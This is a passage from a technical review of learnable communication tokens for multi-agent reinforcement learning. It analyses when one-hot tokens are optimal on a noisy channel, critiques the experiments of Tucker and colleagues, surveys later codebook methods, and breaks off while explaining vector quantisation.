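The reward matrix R sets the reward for each correct guess and each error. If R is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, a correct guess earns 1 and every error earns 0. Positive values off the diagonal give some reward for certain errors, such as when a listener that has to fetch a cup brings a mug.

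Suppose the speaker sends (0, 1, 0) and the listener receives (0.4, 0.7, −0.3). The squared distance from the message to the token (0, 1, 0) is 0.34, against 0.94 for (1, 0, 0) and 2.34 for (0, 0, 1), so a listener that picks the nearest token is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Performance of small signal sets* gives this as the optimal rule when all tokens are equally likely and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and equally strong in every dimension. With only two tokens at distance d, the listener errs if the noise carries the message past the halfway point between them. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each dimension, this happens with probability Q(d/2σ), where Q(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. With σ = 0.5:

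| Squared distance between two tokens | Chance of confusing them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 (two one-hot tokens) | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.04 |

Without noise, any set of distinct tokens earns the full reward, so there is no basis in the model for preferring one set to another. Any advantage of learned tokens in the model is therefore limited to channels that are noisy or have too few dimensions for one-hot tokens.

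### When one-hot tokens are said to be best

Tucker and colleagues looked for the T that maximises the expected reward. They assumed that there are as many tokens as dimensions, the speaker uses all tokens equally often, R is the identity matrix and the noise is Gaussian. Their derivation has three steps.

- Since only correct guesses earn anything, the best tokens maximise the probability that the listener assigns to the true token, averaged over messages.
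- Probabilities add up to 1, so the best tokens also minimise the total probability that the listener assigns to all the wrong tokens.
- With Gaussian noise, they take this to mean that the best tokens maximise the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of tokens.

They state that one-hot tokens are an optimal solution to this last problem inside the hypercube. These tokens may not be optimal if some errors are worse than others, some tokens are more frequent than others, or the numbers of tokens and dimensions differ.

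Their starting formula has a small flaw because it doesn't quite describe a listener that makes the best guess. If the listener gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, it should always guess the first, and it will be right 70 per cent of the time. The formula instead gives the average probability of the true token, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is the score of a listener that guesses at random in proportion to its beliefs. The two scores often rank sets of tokens in the same order, so the later problems matter more.

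### Four tokens that beat one-hot

The proof in the appendix to Tucker and colleagues' paper shows only that one-hot tokens are a local optimum. Small changes to them do not help, but a quite different set might be better. They explained the restriction by noting that other sets are equally good, such as the one you get by swapping every 0 and 1. With four tokens, some sets are strictly better than the one-hot set.

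To see why, we can take one position at a time. If k of the z tokens have a 1 in that position and the others have a 0, then k(z − k) pairs of tokens differ there, and each pair adds 1 to the sum of squared distances. In a one-hot set k is always 1, so each position contributes z − 1. But k(z − k) is largest when k is half of z. For four tokens, this gives 4 per position instead of 3. The tokens 0000, 0110, 1011 and 1101 have two 1s in every position, so their squared distances add up to 16, against 12 for one-hot tokens.

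One-hot tokens are nevertheless a true local optimum. Raising one of their zeros to δ changes the sum by (z − 1)δ² − 2δ. With four tokens, a rise to 0.1 lowers the sum by 0.17, but a rise all the way to 1 increases it by 1. Gradual improvement from a one-hot start would never get across that dip. (The proof omits a term, because it treats the slope of T_i · T_j as zero where the dot product itself is zero. The corrected calculation still gives a local optimum.)

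With two or three tokens, no set in the hypercube has a larger sum than the one-hot set. From four tokens on, some set has a larger sum, and the gap widens as tokens are added. With nine tokens in nine dimensions, each position can contribute 20 to the sum instead of 8.

### Summed distance is the wrong measure

The last step of the derivation replaces the chance of confusion with a sum of squared distances, which behaves differently. The chance of confusion falls steeply as two tokens move apart and then levels off near zero, so extra distance between tokens that are already far apart barely reduces it. Linköping University's *TSKS01 Digital Communication* (2018) gives the standard estimate, in which the error rate is at most the sum of Q(d/2σ) over all pairs, counting each pair in both directions, divided by the number of tokens. The smallest distances dominate this sum. In a sum of squared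 distances, a large distance between one pair can make up for a small distance between another.

For example, take the tokens 000, 000 and 111. Two of them are identical, so the listener can never tell these two apart. Yet the squared distances are 0, 3 and 3, which add up to 6, the same as for three one-hot tokens. The table compares the sums with the share of correct guesses, worked out from the usual formulas for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and all tokens equally likely:

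| Tokens | Sum of squared distances | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 010, 001 | 6 | 87% |
| 000, 000, 111 | 6 | 64% |
| 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 12 | 82% |
| 0000, 0110, 1011, 1101 | 16 | 87% |

The last two rows show that the four-token counterexample does not depend on the faulty measure. No two of its tokens are closer than a pair of one-hot tokens, and four of its six pairs are further apart. So one-hot tokens are not always the best choice, even when all the stated assumptions hold.

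The claim can be repaired for three tokens. The squared distances between any three tokens in the cube add up to at most 6. Each further increase in a pair's squared distance reduces the chance of confusing the pair by less than the one before. The sum of these chances over the three pairs, which is the quantity in the standard estimate, is therefore smallest when each pair has a squared distance of 2, as one-hot tokens do.

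### A limit on length instead of a cube

Much of this depends on the hypercube, which allows a token like 1111. That token is twice as long as a one-hot vector, and longer vectors can be further apart. Engineers more often limit a signal's energy, which is its squared length. The question is then how to place a given number of equally likely signals of equal length so that a receiver identifies them correctly as often as possible through Gaussian noise. This question goes back to an observation by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reported in 1950.

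Mulgund (2026), in *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima*, proved the long-standing conjecture that the best arrangement at every noise level is a regular simplex, in which all signals are equally far apart (an equilateral triangle for three signals, a regular tetrahedron for four). Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Equality Cases of the Weak Simplex Conjecture*, showed that any other arrangement is strictly worse at every noise level, which Mulgund also proved independently.

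One-hot tokens also form a regular simplex, but it is not centred on zero. Shifting all M tokens equally to centre it leaves the distances between them unchanged and reduces their squared length from 1 to (M − 1)/M. Mulgund concludes that a centred simplex does as well as one-hot signals with M/(M − 1) times as much energy. One-hot signals therefore need 33 per cent more energy for four tokens, 11 per cent more for ten and 1 per cent more for a hundred.

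Under a limit on length, then, equal distances are close to ideal if tokens are equally frequent, errors are equally serious and the channel has enough dimensions. Equal distance is therefore an advantage for plain identification through noise, although the first premise describes it as a defect. If the channel has fewer than M − 1 dimensions, a regular simplex doesn't fit, and Mulgund does not identify the best arrangement. Learning the tokens is then more attractive because there is no ready-made code to copy.

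In 1995, long before agents invented symbols, Dietterich and Bakiri made a similar argument about programs that sort examples into classes and give the answer as a string of binary digits. Their paper, *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, compared learning to sending the class through a noisy channel. In the usual one-hot code, any two classes differ in only two digits, so a single wrong digit can't be corrected. Dietterich and Bakiri used longer strings, such as 15 digits for the ten handwritten numerals, with at least seven differences between any two strings, so that the program could correct up to three wrong digits. These codes improved generalisation for both decision trees and neural networks on a wide range of tasks.

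Dietterich and Bakiri also considered codes in which each digit has a meaning, such as "contains a vertical line". They expected these to do worse than error-correcting codes, because numerals with similar shapes get similar strings. In their example, the strings for 4 and 5 differ in one digit. The same conflict arises in the proposal of Tucker and colleagues, because putting similar meanings close together makes noise more likely to confuse them. This is worthwhile only if confusing them does little harm.

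### Two cases where one-hot tokens lose

Tucker and colleagues gave two examples in which one-hot tokens are not best, both with three tokens, three dimensions and σ = 0.5. They simulated the first 100,000 times. (Their text describes σ as a variance, but the rewards match a standard deviation of 0.5.)

In the first example, the reward is 1 if the listener guesses correctly or confuses tokens 1 and 2, and 0 if it confuses either of them with token 3. The average reward was 0.91 with one-hot tokens and 0.96 with an alternative that used 110 for both of the first two tokens and 001 for the third.

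In the second example, R is the identity matrix but the frequencies are unequal. The speaker sends tokens 1 and 2 with probability 0.499 each, and token 3 with probability 0.002. One-hot tokens gave a reward of 0.92. Placing the two frequent tokens at opposite corners of the cube, 000 and 111, and the rare one halfway between them at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gave 0.96.

The problems with the derivation don't affect these results, because the simulations measure the reward directly rather than through a sum of distances. One better set of tokens is enough to show that one-hot tokens are not optimal. The sum of squared distances would not have shown that either alternative is better than one-hot tokens, since it is 6 for the first, the same as for one-hot, and only 4.5 for the second.

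The numbers in the second example are easy to check by hand, because they depend almost entirely on the distance between the two frequent tokens. That distance is √2 for one-hot tokens, which gives a 0.08 chance of confusion, and √3 for opposite corners of the cube, which gives a 0.04 chance. The listener has to know that token 3 is rare. If it chose the nearest token, it would often guess token 3, which lies between the other two, and the reward would drop to about 0.81. The best listener never guesses token 3, so this code gives up one message in 500 to make the others less likely to be confused.

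The first example offers slight evidence that meaningful distances are useful. If a one-hot speaker used the token 100 for both of the first two meanings and 001 for the third, a listener that picks the nearest token would earn about 0.92, up from 0.91. The further rise to 0.96 comes from using all three dimensions to move the two groups from √2 to √3 apart. The second example involves no similarity in meaning, since every error is penalized equally. Both examples therefore support tokens that adapt to the task, which is a broader idea than tokens whose distances mirror meaning.

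The advantage doesn't depend on the cube, at least in the second case. If the limit were on length instead, the two frequent tokens could point in opposite directions, a distance of 2 apart, and the reward would be about 0.98.

The model does explain why similar tokens might end up close together. If the channel is noisy and some errors do less harm than others, the best arrangement puts tokens close together when confusing them does little harm and far apart when it does a lot. Both conditions depend on the game, and the training objective matters too. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Zion et al., 2024) showed that reconstruction games encourage meaningful distances between messages.

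### How a speaker learns its tokens

A designer could work out good tokens for a small game by hand, but usually nobody knows the costs and frequencies in advance. Tucker and colleagues therefore made the tokens part of what the speaker learns. They call these learnable vectors prototypes. The speaker produces a message in three steps:

```
π = f(O)
d = one_hot(argmax_i [g_i + log π_i])
t = d × T
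```

In the first line, O is what the speaker observes and f is a neural network that ends in a softmax, so π holds one probability for each of the z tokens. The second line samples a token by adding Gumbel noise g_i and picking the largest sum (argmax), then represents it as a one-hot vector d. The third line uses d to select a row of the z × c matrix T, and that row is the token t sent over the channel.

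The speaker still uses a one-hot vector internally. T is an embedding table like the one listeners already had, but placed before the noise instead of after it. The speaker can still send only z different messages, so each carries at most log₂ z bits, or about 3.2 bits for nine tokens, however many dimensions the channel has. In their experiments, Tucker and colleagues also squashed each number in t into the range from 0 to 1 to keep the comparison with one-hot tokens fair.

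If the speaker's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), its random draw picked token 2, and T has the rows (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), then the token on the channel is T's second row, (0.8, 0.2).

Training uses MADDPG, in which a separate network, the critic, learns to estimate the reward from what all the agents observe and do. This estimate has a slope with respect to each number in the message. Suppose the slope is (1, −0.5), so that increasing the first number and decreasing the second would raise the expected reward. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the squashing, row 2 of T moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.15). The other rows don't change because the speaker didn't send them.

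The speaker's choice of token also has to improve, and for this the program applies the straight-through trick with the smooth blend (0.27, 0.65, 0.08). The dot product of the slope with each row of T says how much the reward would gain from more of that token:

| Token | Row of T | Dot product with the slope | Change in the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.70 | +0.03 |
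| 3 | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.35 | −0.08 |

Token 1 becomes more likely although the speaker did not send it, because it lies in the direction that the critic favours. As with words, what the speaker learns about one token transfers to its neighbours. A one-hot speaker can get some transfer too, because the critic's first layer gives each token a dense vector that affects the slope.

The extra matrix has z × c numbers to learn, or 27 for nine tokens in three dimensions. Tucker and colleagues accept that this might make learning harder as well as more flexible.

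### Fixing the vocabulary and teaching its meanings

Tucker and colleagues also describe two ways for a designer to influence the tokens. In one, which they call lexicon-setting, the designer fills in T by hand and keeps it fixed. Slopes still pass through T to the rest of the speaker, so the speaker learns when to use each token but cannot move any of them.

They wrote one such vocabulary themselves, for ten kinds of picture, four of them vehicles and six animals. In it "cat" is (0.75, 0.05, 0.3), "bird" is (0.75, 0.05, 0.2), "plane" is (0.25, 0.9, 0.35) and "car" is (0.25, 0.9, 0.45). The cat is 0.1 from the bird and 0.99 from the plane. Placing similar classes close together makes them easier to confuse when the channel is noisy. Their channel had noise of standard deviation 0.05, so a listener choosing only between "plane" and "car" would be wrong about one time in six, but would practically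 never mistake a cat for a plane. They acknowledge that many confusions occurred because tokens for different classes were close together.

Another vocabulary came from a pretrained language model similar to Google's BERT, which turns a sentence into 768 numbers. The researchers ran 68 short phrases such as "Pick the cat" through the model, then reduced the 768 numbers to three with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They chose so few dimensions to force relations among the ten classes.

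A fixed vocabulary does not determine which token the speaker will use for which class. If the reward depends only on whether the listener guesses correctly, ten tokens can stand for ten classes in 3,628,800 equally good ways, and a person who expects "cat" to mean cat will understand almost none of them. The other method, grounding, addresses this with examples. Tucker and colleagues collected a small set of observations, each with the message the speaker ought to send. During training, they added the mean squared difference between the speaker's message and the desired one to the loss, alongside the usual reward term. In the main experiments with pictures, 100 examples were enough, and an extra run with 1,000 gave similar results.

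The vocabulary taken from the language model is the part of the method most like Word2Vec and GloVe, because the distances between its vectors come from a large amount of human text. However, agents with this vocabulary learn to use existing vectors, so they no longer invent their symbols.

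## Experiments with learnable tokens: navigation, image games and human participants

Tucker and colleagues tested their method in three navigation games, a game with photographs and a study in which people read the agents' tokens. In some experiments the agents placed their own tokens in the continuous space, and in others a language model or the researchers placed them. Only the first kind can show that agents develop meaningful distances between symbols by themselves.

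### Three landmarks and a noisy channel

In the navigation games, the agents are particles on a plane. The speaker knows which landmark is the target, and the listener must reach it within 50 time steps. The reward is the negative distance between the listener and the target. The published figures appear to be averages over an episode, so the time spent travelling keeps even a perfect listener's score well below 0.

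The triangle world has three landmarks, each 200 units from the starting point. The channel has nine dimensions, with noise of about 0.9 in each. The learned-token speaker had three tokens and the one-hot speaker had nine. In one version, all the landmarks were equally likely to be the target. In the other, their probabilities were 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The table also includes a second world with nine landmarks. Each figure is the median of five training runs, with the standard error in brackets. Higher figures (closer to 0) are better.

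| World | Targets | Channel dimensions | Noise | Learned tokens | One-hot tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | equally likely | 9 | 0.9 | −124 (12) | −201 (10) |
| Triangle | two likely, one rare | 9 | 0.9 | −100 (4) | −136 (9) |
| Nine points | equally likely | 3 | 0 | −60 (7) | −96 (10) |
| Nine points | equally likely | 9 | 0 | −65 (2) | −66 (6) |
| Nine points | equally likely | 9 | 0.5 | −100 (10) | −132 (2) |

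Learned tokens did much better in the triangle world, and Tucker and colleagues found that they had spread to distant corners of the cube. Three tokens can all be up to √6 apart there, for instance at 111000000, 000111000 and 000000111, which is a one-hot code with each digit repeated three times. Ordinary one-hot tokens are √2 apart. A listener with one guess from a single noisy message would identify the token about 85 per cent of the time with the repeated code and 67 per cent with the ordinary one.

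The gain comes from using spare dimensions. It has nothing to do with similar meanings lying close together, since the best tokens for this game are all equally far apart. One-hot tokens √3 times as long would do equally well, but they would lie outside the cube.

The one-hot score of −201 is also lower than noise alone can explain. A listener that never left the starting point would be 200 units from every landmark and would score −200. According to the paper's appendix, Tucker and colleagues added noise only during training, so a listener that had learned to tell the one-hot tokens apart even roughly should have scored well in the noise-free evaluation. It seems that the one-hot teams never learned to use the channel. In the version with a rare target, the one-hot listener always went to a spot between the two likely landmarks, which is a sensible choice for a listener that ignores its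 messages. In the triangle experiments, then, agents learned to communicate through heavy noise when they could move their tokens apart and mostly failed to when they could not.

### Nine landmarks in three clusters

In the nine-point world, the landmarks are again 200 units from the start but form three clusters of three. Neighbours in a cluster are about 60 units apart, and the clusters are much further apart. Going to the wrong landmark in the right cluster is therefore only a small error. This is the situation where the channel model gives a reason for similar tokens to be close together.

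With three channel dimensions and no noise, one-hot agents have only three tokens for nine landmarks. Their best strategy is to use one token per cluster and send the listener to the cluster's middle landmark, which leaves it 40 units from the target on average. The gap between one-hot and learned tokens was 36. One-hot training was unstable here, so Tucker and colleagues used the best model saved during each run, which if anything favors the one-hot agents. Nine learned tokens in three dimensions did as well as nine in nine dimensions.

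With nine dimensions and no noise, the two methods tied, as the algebra of the listener's first layer leads one to expect.

Noise of 0.5 separated them again. The learned tokens for landmarks in the same cluster moved close together, which made room for the clusters to move apart. The listener then confused neighbours more often and clusters less often. The agents with learned tokens scored −100, close to the −96 of the one-hot agents that had one token per cluster, so both teams were in effect naming clusters. A one-hot team with nine tokens could have done the same by using only three of them. With a single guess at this noise level, it would have identified the cluster about 87 per cent of the time. Its score of −132 suggests that training did not find this solution.

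The clustering is the best evidence in the paper that agents can invent a meaningful arrangement of symbols. The agents had no example messages or English words, so similarity between tokens could come only from the layout of the landmarks. The evidence is thin, though, because it is a picture of the tokens from a separate run with three dimensions and noise of 0.3, and Tucker and colleagues did not measure how well distances between tokens matched distances on the ground.

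### Random landmarks and blended tokens

The third world, called uniform, has two landmarks at random places in a square with sides of 400 units. One agent, the seeker, knows its own position and which landmark is the target. The other, the observer, sees where both landmarks are. Both send a message at each of 100 steps. The seeker has to tell the observer which landmark is the target, and the observer has to reply with that landmark's location. The experiments used no noise, and small amounts of it had made no large difference in early trials.

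| Message | Channel dimensions | Number of tokens | Median reward (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 3 | unlimited | −97.8 (3.8) |
| Learned tokens | 3 | 5 | −113.6 (3.8) |
| One-hot tokens | 5 | 5 | −111.8 (3.4) |

Learned tokens did no better than one-hot tokens here, as the difference of 1.8 is about half a standard error. Real numbers did best because a location is continuous and five tokens can divide the square into only a few regions. Over 200 plotted episodes, the seeker ended up at a handful of places.

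Tucker and colleagues then replaced the observer's message with blends of two learned tokens, going from all of one to all of the other in steps of 10 per cent. They averaged the seeker's destination over 20 trials for each blend. When the message was halfway between two tokens, the seeker often went to a point halfway between the places it associated with them.

This suggests that the seeker had learned something about the space between the tokens, although it had only ever received the tokens themselves. But any network made of smooth or piecewise linear layers tends to give an intermediate response to an intermediate input, so a one-hot listener might do the same. Tucker and colleagues did not test one, so the result can't show that the learned arrangement was responsible. They also report that the intermediate response occurred "often", but give an example and no count.

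### Photographs of unseen animals and vehicles

The image game is a discrimination game with small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The listener chooses between the speaker's photograph and one from another class, so random guessing is right 50 per cent of the time.

The agents received ten numbers per photograph instead of pixels. Tucker and colleagues computed these numbers by running the photograph through an image classifier and compressing the result. The reward was 1 for a correct choice, 0.75 if the listener confused two animals or two vehicles, and 0 if it confused an animal with a vehicle. This makes the game a version of the reward matrix in the channel model, where an error within a group loses a quarter as much reward as an error between groups.

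To test generalisation, they kept one animal and one vehicle out of training. They trained five teams for each of the 24 possible pairs, or 120 teams per method. They then tested every team on 500 rounds with the eight familiar classes and 500 with the two withheld ones. The withheld classes were new to the agents but probably not to the whole system, because the classifier that supplied the ten numbers had been trained on CIFAR-10, apparently with all ten classes.

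The listener's messages at test time came from three sources:

- **The class name.** A language model turned "cat" or "truck" into a vector, which went straight to the listener. One-hot listeners received the one-hot vector for the class.
- **The trained speaker.** It looked at the photograph and chose a token in the usual way.
- **People.** Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote short descriptions of 500 photographs, and the language model turned these into vectors. The researchers kept 1,257 annotations from 51 people. In each round, the listener received a random description of some photograph from the right class, not necessarily of the photograph in question.

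In this game, the learnable-token speaker used one of the two fixed vocabularies instead of its own tokens. The vocabulary was either the language model's embeddings of English labels or the one that the researchers wrote by hand. Before the game began, the speaker also trained on the 100 grounding examples. The agents with real-valued messages also learned from English embeddings, and the one-hot agents learned from 100 examples that gave the class as a one-hot vector.

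These are the percentages of correct choices. Standard errors are between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

| Team | Class name, seen | Class name, unseen | Speaker, seen | Speaker, unseen | People, seen | People, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers, English vectors | 91 | 55 | 91 | 68 | 73 | 53 |
| Tokens from English vectors | 93 | 58 | 93 | 66 | 70 | 56 |
| Tokens placed by hand | 75 | 62 | 80 | 58 | – | – |
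| One-hot | 96 | 50 | 96 | 69 | – | – |

Tucker and colleagues stress the result in the second column. When the listener received the name of a class it had never seen, the score was 58 per cent with tokens from English vectors, 55 with real numbers and 50 with one-hot tokens. The one-hot score was almost inevitable, because the listener's row of weights for a withheld class gets no useful training. The lead of English vectors over real numbers is about two standard errors of the difference, and it shrank to two points (57 against 55) in a second experiment with 1,000 examples.

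A score of 58 per cent is clearly, but not far, above chance. A listener that identified the answer in 16 per cent of rounds and guessed in the rest would score the same. The choice was always between an animal and a vehicle, and replacing the class name with just the word "animal" or "vehicle" gave 60 per cent, so the listener got no benefit from the finer distinctions in the English vectors.

The result with hand-placed tokens may explain why the scores are so low. Even when the researchers put all the animals in one region and all the vehicles in another, making the messages as clear as possible, the listener was right only 62 per cent of the time. It probably struggled mostly with the photographs, since it had to recognise from ten numbers that an unfamiliar picture showed an animal.

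When the trained speaker described the unseen photographs itself, the advantage disappeared. Teams using one-hot vectors scored 69 per cent, those using real numbers 68 and those using tokens from English vectors 66. The speaker can respond to a cat with a token that both agents know, such as the one for "dog", and the listener picks whichever photograph looks more like a dog. The distances between tokens on the channel matter only when the listener receives a vector that is new to it, and in this experiment such vectors came from outside the team.

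People's descriptions included synonyms such as "puppy", features such as "furry", and some mistakes (one person took a horse for an ostrich). For seen classes, listeners with English-based tokens chose correctly 70 per cent of the time, even though they had trained with only about eight distinct vectors. There is no one-hot figure because that format cannot represent a free description. Tucker and colleagues did not try having a program replace each description with the nearest class name and send that name's one-hot token, though this might have worked well for seen classes.

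### Removing the noise and the unequal costs

Tucker and colleagues also ran the image game without the noise, without the unequal penalties for errors, and without either. All four versions, including the original, use the tokens from English vectors. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Noise in training | Cost of errors | Class name, seen | Class name, unseen | People, seen | People, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
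| yes | unequal | 93 (0.7) | 58 (1.0) | 70 (0.4) | 56 (0.6) |
| yes | equal | 96 (0.4) | 53 (1.0) | 76 (0.2) | 54 (0.7) |
| no | unequal | 91 (0.7) | 55 (1.0) | 71 (0.4) | 54 (0.5) |
| no | equal | 96 (0.4) | 53 (0.8) | 74 (0.3) | 53 (0.5) |

For unseen class names, the version with both noise and unequal costs beat the version with neither by 5 points, nearly four standard errors of the difference. Most of this gain seems to depend on the costs. With noise present, unequal costs added 5 points, or about 3.5 standard errors. Noise added 3 points, or about two standard errors, when costs were unequal and nothing when they were equal. However, unequal costs lowered accuracy on seen classes by 3 to 5 points when the message was a class name and by 3 to 6 when it was a person's description, presumably because the agents had less reason to tell a cat from a dog.

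The tokens in this experiment were fixed, so neither noise nor costs could move them, and the relations between them were the same in all four versions. Only the networks of the speaker and the listener could change. The table therefore supports the claim that a listener generalises slightly better to new vectors if it trains with noisy ones and has a reason to group animals and vehicles. This claim is narrower than the theory Tucker and colleagues take the table to support, in which noise makes agents learn a space instead of separate tokens and unequal costs create relations between those tokens.

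### People reading tokens without labels

In the last experiment, people took the listener's place. This time the agents trained on all ten classes and learned the token positions, using a two-dimensional channel with noise of 0.2. Learning such a code from the reward alone is hard, so Tucker and colleagues added a training signal that pushed the speaker to choose a different token for each class. The agents therefore learned where to place each token, but the class labels determined which photographs shared one.

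Each participant saw a flat map with eight of the ten tokens marked as blue dots and labelled in English. An unlabelled red dot marked one of the other two tokens. The participant then saw two photographs, one for each missing class, and chose the one that the red dot most likely represented. One photograph always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so a participant who noticed that the red dot lay among the animals could answer at once. For comparison, another group saw a map made from the English embeddings of the class names.

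| Map | Answers | Participants | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English embeddings | 597 | 55 | 65.8% |
| Learned tokens, run 1 | 294 | 36 | 49.3% |
| Learned tokens, run 2 | 301 | 47 | 76.1% |
| Learned tokens, run 3 | 296 | 39 | 70.3% |
| Learned tokens, run 4 | 300 | 38 | 79.0% |
| Learned tokens, run 5 | 305 | 38 | 74.1% |

On average, people chose correctly 70 per cent of the time with the learned tokens and 66 per cent with the English map. A chi-squared test on all 2,093 answers gave p = 0.073, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Accuracy in run 1 was at chance. Tucker and colleagues found that the team in that run had never reached a high reward and that its animal and vehicle tokens had not separated. They called the failure a common problem of reinforcement learning. Without run 1, the average rises to 75 per cent and the test gives p < 0.0001.

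The reason for leaving out run 1 is plausible, and they could have applied it before anyone saw the map, by looking at the reward. However, they gave it only after the results were in, and failing in one training run out of five is part of how the method performs. The test also treats every answer as independent, although the answers came from 253 people looking at a handful of maps. If each training run counts as one observation, the standard error of the average is 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point lead over the English map.

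The more secure finding is that four of the five learned maps were clearly readable, with scores of 70 to 79 per cent against a chance level of 50. The experiment had no group with one-hot tokens. Such a group would have had little information to use, because an unlabelled one-hot token is equally far from all the labelled ones.

In earlier work, Lazaridou and colleagues trained their speaker to use symbols with conventional names and showed participants the English name for each symbol. Participants had to work out how a familiar word such as "dolphin" might apply to a picture of water, which was less demanding than interpreting a symbol without a name.

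### Invented and borrowed distances

The table below sorts the 2021 experiments by where the tokens' positions and meanings came from.

| Experiment | Source of token positions | Source of token meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation worlds | agents' training | agents' training |
| Image game | language model or researchers | 100 labelled examples |
| Human study, learned maps | agents' training | class labels |
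| Human study, English map | language model | class names |

In the navigation experiments and the learned maps, the agents arrived at the distances themselves. But the underlying similarities came from the designers, who placed the landmarks in clusters or set a small penalty for confusing a cat with a dog. The agents discovered how to express these penalties as positions in the channel. That is an achievement, but it is closer to learning a good code for a known table of penalties than to discovering that cats resemble dogs.

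The 58 per cent on unseen class names looks most like the generalisation that embeddings brought to language processing, but it depends on distances between words that a language model had learned from human text. The model had learned that "cat" and "dog" are alike, for example, and the researchers carried this knowledge into the channel. Kim's sentence classifier had the same advantage when it started from Word2Vec vectors. The experiment therefore extends the lesson about pretrained vectors to messages between agents, but it does not show that agents can produce such vectors without text.

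### Reuse since 2021

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2021 experiments. The fullest reuse is *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022), which involved four of the seven original researchers. In one of its games, a parent has 20 steps to find a child lost on a 9 × 9 grid. The child sends a token for its location. Agents trained with learnable tokens ended up using nine of them, each for a different patch of the grid.

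This paper measured whether distances between tokens matched distances between the places they stood for, which was not measured in the nine-point world. The two correlated, with r² of about 0.5 (0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). For one-hot tokens r² was 0, because all distances between them are equal. The agents developed these distances without English vectors or labelled examples. In a second game, where cars cross a junction without seeing each other, the tokens' meanings were less distinct. A token often stood for several places, and a car sent the same token whether it was about to brake or to move.

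Karten and colleagues then had people join the team in the lost-child game. After exclusions, 76 participants played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with numbered tokens laid out on a flat map. In the one-hot condition the map looked the same, but the researchers shuffled which token went where for each participant, so only the other group could use the layout to guess what a token meant.

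| Condition | Steps to find the child, both roles | Steps when the person was the child |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tokens | 12.74 | 13.09 |
| One-hot tokens | 13.64 | 14.54 |

The overall difference was significant (p = 0.017) and came from the rounds in which the person was the child and chose the token to send (p = 0.001). When the person was the parent and had to interpret the agent's token, there was no significant difference. Participants in the 2021 study could interpret tokens, but they had eight labelled tokens to compare with, whereas these participants had to work out the meanings by playing. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent keeps exploring after a misleading message, which would make the choice of token matter less. People in the child's role also sped up more over the rounds with learned tokens than with one-hot ones. This is stronger evidence than the 2021 study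 provided, since the experiment included a one-hot group and its tokens were not derived from English, though the gain was about one step in thirteen.

The 2021 tokens have done less well than other kinds of learned message. In the 2021 paper, agents that used them needed more training than agents with real-valued messages, and in the harder junction game they crossed safely 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent for real-valued messages. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, reran two of the navigation worlds and preferred a newer method based on a codebook. *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* also describes the newer method as more informative, but describes both methods as producing the kind of clustering found in word embeddings.

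Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) used prototype tokens as a baseline in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*. They had language models play the same team games as the agents and write messages to each other in English. During training, an extra loss term pulled each agent's message, a vector of 256 numbers, towards the embedding of what a language model wrote in a similar situation. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, these agents finished in fewer steps than agents with prototype tokens or any other baseline, over three training runs. Their messages were both real-valued and tied to English, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the link to English from that of a channel that can carry more information.

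In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to discrete symbols but still drew on a language model. Their agents learn a compressed set of symbols, and data from the language model then ties those symbols to human concepts. The method resembles the 2021 image game but uses a far better model.

Other recent work uses learned token vectors without comparing them with either of the 2021 alternatives, one-hot tokens and prototypes. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026), agents with a codebook succeeded in 38.8 per cent of simulated rescue missions, against 13.8 per cent without communication and 35.2 per cent when agents shared everything they saw. Each message can be sent as the number of one of 16 codebook entries, which takes 4 bits. A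 one-hot token with 16 positions identifies an entry equally well, so a listener with a copy of the codebook never needs to receive the learned vectors. *CtD* (2026), which also gives its agents a codebook, names the 2022 method of Tucker and colleagues as the only earlier use of one in emergent communication known to its authors.

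## Learning a codebook while rewarding informative and simple messages

In the 2021 method, the speaker scores its tokens with a softmax and picks one, so a token's position in the space doesn't affect the choice. With a codebook, the speaker's network instead produces a point in the space, and the program sends the closest of K learned vectors, a step called vector quantisation. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu used this step in 2017 in VQ-VAE, a model that compresses and then reconstructs its inputs, and most codebook methods for agents build on their way of training it.

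### One step with a codebook of three vectors

Suppose the codebook holds A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0), and the speaker's network produces z = (0.8, 0.4). The squared distances from z are 0.20 to A, 1.00 to B and 3.40 to C, so the listener receives A.

The listener's error has a slope with respect to the vector it received, say (0.2, −0.6), which means that a larger second number would have reduced the error. Picking the nearest vector blocks gradients just as picking a token does, so the program uses the straight-through trick again and copies the slope from A to z. *Personalized Digital Semantic Communication for Image Transmission with Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a compact formula for this:

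z̃ = z + sg[c − z]

Here c is the chosen codebook vector, and sg, for "stop-gradient", means the program treats what is in the brackets as a constant. z̃ equals c, but its slope with respect to z is 1.

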